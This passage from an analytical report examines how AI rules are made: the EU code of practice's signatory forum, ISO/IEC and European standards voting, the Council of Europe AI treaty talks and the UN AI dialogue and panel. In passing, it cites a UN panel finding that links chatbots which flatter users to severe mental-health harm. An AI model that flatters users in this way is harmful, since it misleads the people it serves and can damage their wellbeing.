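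Companies also have a standing forum for discussing such questions, the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, dealt with clauses that let a company argue that its model adds little to existing risks. Anthropic's old exception for reckless competitors would have tempted it to make this argument. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The Office also said that providers may have to study how people use a model after release and use what they learn in their risk assessments.

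This evidence suggests that the AI Office has used the Taskforce to tighten the code rather than to let companies loosen it. But only signatories are members, and the Commission describes no similar forum for the charities, writers and academics who commented on the drafts. If the Office later decides that English-only tests are enough, the researcher will probably learn of it from a report of the Taskforce meeting.

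## Technical standards at ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies

The Directives, the current procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), require committees to respond to every comment they receive, whereas the experts who drafted the EU's code could leave comments unanswered. Countries then vote on the text, with one vote each. But a reply is only useful to people who can get a comment to the committee, and countries cast their formally equal votes after the text has been drafted.

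The two committees that matter most here are SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international standards on AI, and JTC 21, which writes European ones. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The voting members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and BSI in Britain. Most such bodies are private non-profits rather than government departments.

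### From proposal to publication

A national body can join an ISO/IEC committee as a participating member (P-member), which takes a full part and must vote, or as an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. Countries outside the committee can still vote on the last two drafts.

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, another committee or certain outside organisations propose a standard | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, at least four or five of which must also supply experts |
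| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment for at least eight weeks | Consensus among P-members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies can vote and comment for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies can vote for six weeks | The same two conditions |
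| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard | No further vote |

The experts in the working group act in a personal capacity, even though national bodies appoint them. The secretariat has to list how it handled each comment on the committee draft. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree, and a text that needs no technical changes after the enquiry goes straight to publication.

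Under the Directives, the committee's leadership judges whether an objection prevents consensus. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve such an objection, but it may record the disagreement and proceed. The objector can appeal.

The European committee follows a similar sequence of working draft, public enquiry, meetings to resolve comments, and final validation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. The researcher from the digital-rights charity could therefore object to English-only tests without joining a standards body, if she heard about the draft in time.

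### How many votes stop a draft

Suppose that 30 P-members and six other countries vote on an ISO/IEC draft about testing AI models. Ten P-members vote against it and everyone else votes for it. The draft has the support of 20 of the 30 P-members, exactly the two-thirds it needs. It still fails, because the ten votes against are about 28 per cent of all 36 and the limit is a quarter. With nine votes against, exactly a quarter, it would have passed.

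The ten opponents can include countries that are not P-members because, as ISO points out, the second condition also counts votes from countries that took no part in developing the standard. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments are not counted. If two of the ten opponents sent no comments, the draft would pass by 26 votes to 8.

This veto is weaker than the one a state has over a treaty, and harder to use. Besson wanted states to explain themselves when they block a decision, and standards bodies already have to. If a ballot fails, the committee can also revise the draft and try again.

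The vote is less useful for improving a text. A national body cannot make its vote in favour conditional on changes, and the committee cannot make technical changes to a final draft that has passed. A national body that wants tests in more languages, for example, has to persuade the experts earlier or try to defeat the whole standard.

### Speaking without a vote

Outside organisations can take part in ISO/IEC committees as liaisons, but they have no vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a category A liaison attends committee meetings and can propose new standards, and the committee must treat its comments like those of a country. Its experts can also lead a working group. A category C liaison joins one working group and cannot lead it. Category B is reserved for intergovernmental organisations and mainly gives them access to documents.

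Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve a liaison. Applicants in categories A and C must be non-profit, which excludes individual companies but not the associations that represent them. Category A applicants must also be open to members worldwide or across a broad region. A national charity would probably have to work through an international federation or its own country's standards body.

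EU law guarantees representation to small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers through four organisations that receive EU money but have no vote. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission reported that one of them, Small Business Standards, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Leading a working group can give an organisation without a vote more influence over the text than most of the countries that will vote on it.

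### Who can afford to write standards

Positions like these take a lot of time, and experts usually cover their own costs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes a participant from a non-profit who needed nine months to get access to the documents. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people really follow the work and that at most five write the standards. Large companies can pay someone to do this writing. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI.

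This complaint comes from within the AI industry as well as from campaigners. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, and his paper with Jäck and Ebel, *Making digital regulation work* (2025), also found an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. The three also worry that the cost of following the standards could be a barrier to start-ups entering the market.

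Money also affects the national votes. A company with branches in several countries can join the standards body in each of them, and some insiders suspect that companies hire consultants to speak for them in other countries. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make nearly the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

Each delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, so it matters who sits on these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees on AI. Civil society made up 4 per cent of the French committee and held two of the 89 seats in Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. In the ballot above, a company that persuaded ten national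 committees could stop the draft, although nothing shows that any company has done this.

### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to belong to the committee or whom others described as members.

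| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

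Corporate Europe Observatory's list is far from complete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, puts it at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think its method favoured any group. That seems optimistic, because consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

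The European Commission (2025) replied that inclusiveness was a priority. In a passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, it also acknowledged that industry still provided most participants, and defended this by saying that the standards were highly technical. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire that the inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

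Both counts could be accurate. Companies alone account for only 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted with them. If consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the same committee would have a majority from outside industry. The public cannot check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even there, the membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

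### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

European standards are voluntary, but the EU gives some of them a special status. The Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. When they deliver it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning officials presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that it complies.

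The presumption matters a lot under the AI Act, because companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and policing. The Act requires their providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, for example, but leaves the details of what companies must do largely to the standards.

The legal effect of harmonised standards has also given the public a right to read them, although standards bodies usually sell them. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of some of these standards. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law.

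The judgment concerns access to standards, not how they are written. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It said the judgment therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a reasonable reading of a ruling based on legal effects, but it gives people a right to the text only once they can no longer influence it. The public enquiry helps by opening the draft to comment, but it does not reveal who wrote the draft or which arguments the experts rejected.

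Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. She noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical choices (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

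### The standard that the Commission found unsuitable

JTC 21 often begins with a text from SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors represented companies.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. SC 42 already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, edited by a Microsoft employee who was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. In the dispute over whether Europe should adopt that standard, large technology companies pushed hard for adoption, according to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21.

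Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act deals with products. The two texts also define "risk" differently. In the ISO/IEC standard it is risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own lost profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The argument delayed work on the subject by more than a year. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act.

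The European standard EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act in late 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17.

### Which standards reach frontier models

The Commission's request for standards from CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. These standards matter to a lab if it sells a high-risk system, or if a customer builds one on its model and asks for information. For the model alone, the EU relies on its code of practice.

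| Standard | Status in late 2026 | Relevance to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, on AI security | Published | Covers generative AI directly, without a presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Published in 2023 | A lab can choose to follow it |
| EN 18286, on quality management | Published and in the Official Journal | Applies to high-risk systems, including those built on frontier models |
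| Other JTC 21 standards for the AI Act, such as risk management | Planned, but not yet in the Official Journal | Same as EN 18286 |
| Harmonised standard for general-purpose models | Outside the Commission's current request | Would apply to the models themselves |

The security standard comes from ETSI, a third European standards body, which the Commission left out of its request on AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that cover a model from design to retirement and address threats such as poisoned training data. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text partly to a voluntary code by the British government, which had consulted on it internationally in 2024. Britain thus contributed to a European standard even though it no longer has a vote on EU laws.

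The other standards are late. The Commission wanted JTC 21 to finish in 2025, and told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gap. The EU has since postponed the duties the standards are meant to explain. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Providers therefore have about a year between the first harmonised standard and the first deadline. Kilian and colleagues had argued that providers needed at least 12 months.

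The delay also affects who gets heard. ETUC reports that JTC 21 adopted a new calendar in late 2025 with strict time limits for resolving comments. Some limit is needed to end years of argument, but a short deadline is easier for a company with four experts to meet than for a charity with one. The committee could have eased this pressure by using the postponement to allow more time for comments. The postponement did not apply to the separate duties for general-purpose models. For now, the EU's main rules for the most capable models come from the AI Act and a code that no country voted on line by line, while countries vote on standards for recruitment software.

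### Equal votes or control of the text?

Supporters of the standards bodies can make a good normative case for their procedure. A small country has the same vote at SC 42 as the United States, just over a quarter of the votes can block a draft, and opponents must give reasons. Pauwelyn and colleagues asked for much of this when they contrasted thick consensus with the thin consent behind treaties.

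Giving each country one vote is fair only if each vote represents a different people. A government delegate can claim to represent a people because he answers, however indirectly, to voters. A national standards body takes its position from a committee in which companies are often the majority. Some of those companies sit on several national committees, so one company can influence several countries' votes. A country that cannot spare an expert to help with drafting can only vote on a text that others wrote.

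ISO/IEC 42001 fits poorly with the view that whoever controls the drafting controls the outcome, although critics who hold that view are closer to the truth. The standard's supporters had a finished text, an editor in both committees and a European policy of favouring international standards, but Europe did not adopt it for Article 17. Other experts objected, and their objections had more force in JTC 21 than at SC 42 because the Commission could deny the text legal effect, even though its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without a vote. ISO/IEC 42001 remains an international standard, which SC 42 could publish without any public authority's approval.

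The Commission says it can check whether a standard follows EU law but cannot interfere with technical content that does. Drafters therefore have a lot of discretion when the law is vague. If legislators ask only for "acceptable" risk, a standard can list steps for detecting bias without setting a limit on it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

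Publishing the names of the experts' employers and the replies to comments would make it easier to see whose arguments won, but it would not give the committee a mandate to decide how much discrimination people should tolerate. The EU's legislators would have to set that limit themselves and leave the standards bodies to work out how to measure discrimination.

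## The Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. The Council is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty requires states that ratify it to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Only states had votes in the negotiation, and charities and companies were excluded from the drafting.

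### Who took part

Preparations began in 2019 in a committee that let charities, academics and companies join its working groups, although only member states could take decisions. The committee ran a consultation in 2021 and finished that year with a list of possible elements for a treaty. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the text.

| Participants | Plenary meetings | Drafting group | Vote in the committee |
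|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | None of its own |
| Non-member states, such as the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Mexico | Yes | Yes, as potential parties | No |
| Civil society, academics and companies | Yes, as observers | No | No |

TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 11 non-member states, including the Vatican, took part in work on the treaty. China, India and Russia did not, according to Hoxtell's (2025) *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which is based partly on anonymous interviews. Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Industry participants included Meta, Microsoft and IBM, and civil society participants included the rights group AlgorithmWatch and the Conference of International NGOs.

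An organisation without observer status could join only if the member states agreed by consensus. The committee admitted Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation in September 2022, and four more organisations, including the European Consumer Organisation, in January 2023. The researcher's digital-rights charity would have had to apply too before she could comment on English-only tests.

The 46 votes also represented fewer than 46 independent positions, because the European Commission negotiated for all 27 EU countries, more than half of the Council's members. When the committee first read a draft in September 2022, the EU had not yet agreed on its negotiating instructions, so neither the Commission nor those 27 governments could take an official position on the text. Hoxtell reports that the negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023.

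### How the drafting group closed

The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, supplied the first text, known as the "zero draft". According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the committee decided at its September 2022 plenary that potential parties to the treaty would form a drafting group and report to the plenary.

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business observer, gave a different account of the meeting. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that the United States proposed the closed group and Canada and Britain supported it, but the committee never formally approved it. By this account, the minutes presented a proposal as a decision. The official report is dated 13 January 2023, nearly four months after the meeting, and the committee amended it before adopting it.

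Whatever happened in September, the committee settled the question of observers' access to the drafting group in January 2023. Six observer organisations had written to the chair to complain of being excluded. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January plenary records that they asked to join the group or at least to watch it. At the meeting, they again asked to sit in without taking part. Four member states supported closer observation. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the countries sympathetic to outside expertise, but says everyone went along after Britain and the EU suggested keeping the group closed.

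The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the six, later blamed non-member states for shutting NGOs out. If ICC is right, non-member states did propose the exclusion. But only member states had a vote in January, and they upheld the decision.

Schneider gave several reasons for keeping the group closed.

- The committee had already decided on its working methods.
- Involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them.
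- The preparatory committee had consulted civil society, academics and industry extensively, and the zero draft drew on that work.
- Observers would remain involved through the plenary.

Government officials gave Hoxtell two further reasons: a smaller group would work faster, and states would speak more frankly in private, because their positions had been leaking.

### What observers could still do

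Under Schneider's plan, the plenary would meet before and after every session of the drafting group. Observers could propose wording before a session. Within a few days after the session, they would receive the new text with a rationale for the changes, and they could comment again until the next plenary. On paper, this procedure was better than the one for the EU's code of practice, whose drafters did not have to explain individual changes. But it did not give observers a right to a reply, because the rationale only had to explain changes and could leave out proposals that the drafters ignored.

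The arrangement worked less well in practice. Hoxtell found that the drafting group's documents were confidential, so observers could not easily consult their own members about them. Observers also had little time to comment, and civil society groups often repeated their written points in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

The committee made some drafts public, releasing a revised zero draft in February 2023 and a consolidated draft in July. In December it also decided to publish the text for the final reading, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Readers could therefore see how the wording changed, but not which governments had asked for the changes or the arguments they had made for them.

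### The choice over private companies

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The zero draft appears to have covered them. It contained general principles for AI, definitions of AI "providers" and "users", and additional requirements for the public sector, which would make little sense if the whole treaty applied only to public bodies. But at the first reading in September 2022, some delegations already wanted the treaty to focus mainly on public authorities.

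In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reported an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. Negotiators considered two models. Under an opt-out, a state would have to apply the treaty to companies unless it exempted itself. Under an opt-in, the treaty would apply to public authorities, and each state would choose whether to extend it to companies.

The Commission wanted the opt-out, which matched the EU's own AI Act. American officials told the other delegations that they could accept binding rules only on government use of AI, since Congress had not passed a law that would let them promise more. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024, with the United States and its allies threatening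 not to sign.

The final text is close to the American position. Article 3 applies the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A state must also address the risks from all other companies' AI "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take other appropriate measures.

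Hoxtell describes the treaty's coverage of companies as an opt-in that exempts most private-sector activity, which slightly overstates the exemption. A state that declines to extend the treaty to companies must still address the risks they create, but this duty is vague and the state chooses how to meet it.

The declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how differently parties can choose to address private actors. Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, so companies there already know what this involves. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without specifying any.

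### What observers asked for and what states agreed

Civil society groups made their main demands early and repeated them. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), published two weeks after the January plenary, asked the drafters to treat the preparatory committee's work as a minimum. A later joint appeal, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, focused on companies and national security.

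| What civil society observers asked for | What states agreed |
|---|---|
| Equal coverage of the public and private sectors | Full coverage of public authorities and companies acting for them, with a choice for each state over other companies |
| No blanket exemption for national security and defence | An exemption for national security, on the understanding that such activities respect international law |
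| Duties at every stage, including early research | A text that covers the whole life cycle of AI systems but leaves out most research before release |
| Explicit bans on unacceptable uses | No list of banned uses, though authorities should be able to impose bans or moratoriums |
| Assessments of the effects on human rights and democracy | A duty to carry out such assessments |

The order of events in the first four rows does not establish that closing the drafting group weakened the treaty. Some delegations had asked in the open plenary for a focus on the public sector, at the same meeting that recorded the decision to close the group. The zero draft already left out national defence, which is outside the Council's mandate. And the EU, which sat in the drafting group and had far more leverage than any charity, failed to get companies covered by default.

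Access to the drafting group does not explain who won, because companies were also excluded and got most of what they wanted. Hoxtell reports that business representatives said little because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Far fewer of them came to the plenaries after the July 2023 draft.

The successes that civil society claims should be treated with the same caution. Hoxtell credits observers with securing the duty to assess risks and effects, but the zero draft already had a chapter on this, so observers may only have helped to keep it in the text. The detailed assessment method is in a separate document, which states may use or ignore. His other examples are the wording on international law in the security exemption and some language on environmental effects in the treaty's explanatory report. One of his interviewees said that the groups'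 arguments had influenced governments' positions, which is useful evidence but comes from a single anonymous source.

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments that disregard human rights could not join and then claim an exemption. The European Commission could not agree because EU governments, which had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, had not authorized it to. This reversed the usual roles, with civil society groups on the American side and EU governments as the obstacle.

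The harm from secrecy may have been clearest here. A charity that knows its own government is blocking a proposal can take the matter to that country's parliament and newspapers. If it knows only that "some delegations" object, it has to appeal to every government at once. Some observers learned more from leaks, but groups that relied on the official record had little information to act on.

### How far it reaches frontier models

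The treaty binds states and has no special rules for the most capable models. For these models, it matters most when a public authority uses them. If a ministry uses a frontier model to help decide benefit claims, the state must assess the risks to people's rights. Anyone significantly affected must be able to get information about the system and challenge the result. If its developer had tested the model only in English and many claimants wrote in another language, a researcher could argue that the risk assessment was inadequate.

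The treaty applies to labs much less directly. When a lab sells a chatbot to the public, its duties depend on what its customers' governments have declared under Article 3. In the EU, the AI Act imposes those duties regardless of the treaty. An intelligence agency's use of the same model falls under the national security exemption.

Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI before a system is available, such as whether to train a more dangerous model and what tests to run on it. The testing exception might cover a test in which AI agents attack outside organisations, as happened in 2026, but no court or treaty body has yet had to decide.

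### Signed but not in force

By September 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the treaty. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, the only signatory to have done so. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are, such as Norway or Britain.

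In the meantime, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out, drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", because it has the form of a binding agreement but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based rules without having to change their laws yet.

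European negotiators accepted a weaker clause on companies largely to keep the United States in the treaty. This concession seems to have gained them little, since Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify. Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted the weaker clause and might have stayed out without it, but none of them has ratified either.

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it, discuss its interpretation and consider amendments. The parties will adopt the Conference's rules of procedure after entry into force, and the first few countries to ratify will have the most influence over them. Charities and companies therefore do not yet know whether they will be able to attend, speak or receive an answer. Hoxtell expected the negotiating committee's observers to keep their status in a successor committee at the Council of Europe,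 but that committee is separate from the Conference.

### Accountable governments behind closed doors

The principle of state consent supports reserving votes for governments. A treaty needs somebody who can commit Slovenia to it and then change Slovenian law, and a charity can do neither. But the principle does not justify keeping charities out of the room. At the January meeting, the observers asked only to sit silently at the back, which would not have taken away any state's vote.

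Schneider and the officials whom Hoxtell interviewed had to rely instead on the stronger argument that negotiators need privacy. A negotiator who offers to give up a demand may not want the offer reported in the press before getting anything in return. The final compromise on companies required concessions from both sides, and it might have been harder to reach in front of groups that had campaigned against it. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* counters that civil society took part when the Council modernised its privacy convention. That example shows that open drafting is possible at the Council, but the comparison is imperfect because the privacy convention was an existing treaty, while the AI treaty was new and had to suit the United States.

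Negotiating in private also weakens the claim that governments are accountable for what they agree to. The official reports of the two plenaries rarely name the country behind an argument. They refer to "some Delegations" that favoured a focus on the public sector, and to four member states that supported the observers. A Slovenian voter has to read a business federation's notes to learn that her government was sympathetic. Her parliament can question the minister and reject the treaty, but it can no longer change the text.

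Elected politicians also had doubts about the treaty. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Assembly could only express an opinion. Besson's proposal that governments bring a mandate from their parliaments would have let politicians raise this concern before the text was final.

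Votes in the committee were also a poor guide to influence. The United States had no vote, yet it got a clause that the Commission, speaking for 27 voting states, had opposed. It had leverage because the others wanted its signature and it could refuse to sign. Meta had the same kind of leverage over the EU's code. Observers in Strasbourg had no power to join the treaty, so they could not threaten to stay out of it. They could only argue, and to do that they needed to know what they were arguing against.

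The objection that closed drafting left the public without reasons is therefore stronger than the objection that it weakened the obligations. Under Schneider's plan, the drafting group was to write a rationale for its changes, but these explanations went to the participants rather than the public. The published explanatory report helps people interpret what states agreed, but does not explain why states rejected observers' proposals. The committee could have published the rationales after adopting the text, along with short answers to the main proposals it had rejected, while still letting diplomats bargain in private. The Conference of the Parties could still adopt such a rule for its own work, if enough signatories ratify the treaty for it to meet.

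## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI

Unlike the Council of Europe's drafting group, the United Nations Dialogue on AI is open to charities and companies, which share many of its sessions with ministers. Nobody votes at the Dialogue because it has no rules to adopt. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Dialogue and a scientific panel on 26 August 2025. It had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The Assembly adopted the rules for both without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The rules exclude military uses of AI.

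### What resolution 79/325 created

| | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All governments, plus accredited charities, companies, universities and other organisations | 40 experts, each serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Who appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members |
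| Who speaks | Governments and other participants, for up to two days a year | The panel's co-chairs, who present its report to the Dialogue and update the Assembly up to twice a year |
| What document results | A summary by the co-chairs | An annual report, with shorter briefs on single themes |
| What force it has | None | None, since the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

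The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write the summary, which gives them nearly all the drafting power. No one has to approve the summary, so a government that dislikes a sentence cannot block it. The resolution also gives no one a right of reply.

### Choosing the panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. Secretary-General António Guterres had to balance regions and genders in his list, consider governments' nominations, and include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly could have appointed his 40 nominees by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote.

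The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States, which had got its way in Strasbourg without a vote, lost heavily in New York. The defeat did it little harm, because the panel cannot require anyone to act.

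The Assembly voted on the list of 40 experts as a whole, so Ukraine could only accept them all, reject them all or abstain. It supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

### How independent is it?

*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency ITU, describes the panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution. The resolution is less strict, because it bars employees of the UN system from the panel but not employees of governments or AI labs. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, and the resolution does not spell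 out what should happen when a member has one.

Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This seems the right request for a scientific body, because outsiders can then check whether members followed their own rules. Doubts about the panel continued after its first report. In July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published an article in Tech Policy Press under a headline stating that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

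### The first report

The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. It released a preliminary report about a week before the Geneva meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report's findings across seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel's report also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

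Its main argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend any policy, because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. Besson's complaint that international bodies hand political questions to experts has less force here, because the panel can report how fast agents are improving, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

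The panel makes no recommendations, but it can still influence governments by choosing what to cover. Participants at a meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, rights groups and academics, thought that the panel's report led with AI's opportunities and neglected risks specific to particular places. They welcomed that it addressed accountability and did not treat AI as inevitable. Because the panel synthesises existing research, its reports are unlikely to cover workers who label training data unless somebody has already studied them.

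### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from a civil society project on digital policy, counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 non-governmental or international organisations. The day after the Dialogue, however, one of the co-chairs put the number of participants at about 2,200, while the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, puts it above 4,200. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but if 163 is right, about 30 were missing.

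Non-governmental organisations needed accreditation and had to register by 25 June, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. The researcher from the digital-rights charity could have gone to Geneva to represent her employer, but not as a private citizen worried about English-only tests.

The published programme gave governments about three and a half hours for national statements, or about 77 seconds each if all 163 delegations had spoken. Other participants had a separate hour on the first day, and governments and organisations shared the final session. The discussions on the Dialogue's four themes were also open to both, and speakers signed up in advance. These discussions ran two at a time. Safety and human rights were scheduled for the same three hours on the second morning, so a charity with one delegate could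 not follow both, as a company with four could.

The organisers did give outsiders a part in running these sessions. CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* explains that one government representative and one person from civil society, academia or industry would co-chair each theme, helping to shape its agenda, moderate the discussion and balance participation across regions. This is more than the EU offered civil society when it chose who would write its code. But the United Nations asked governments to send ministers or other high-level officials and everyone else to send "senior representatives", so the researcher would probably have had to send her director.

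### What happened to 1,500 submissions

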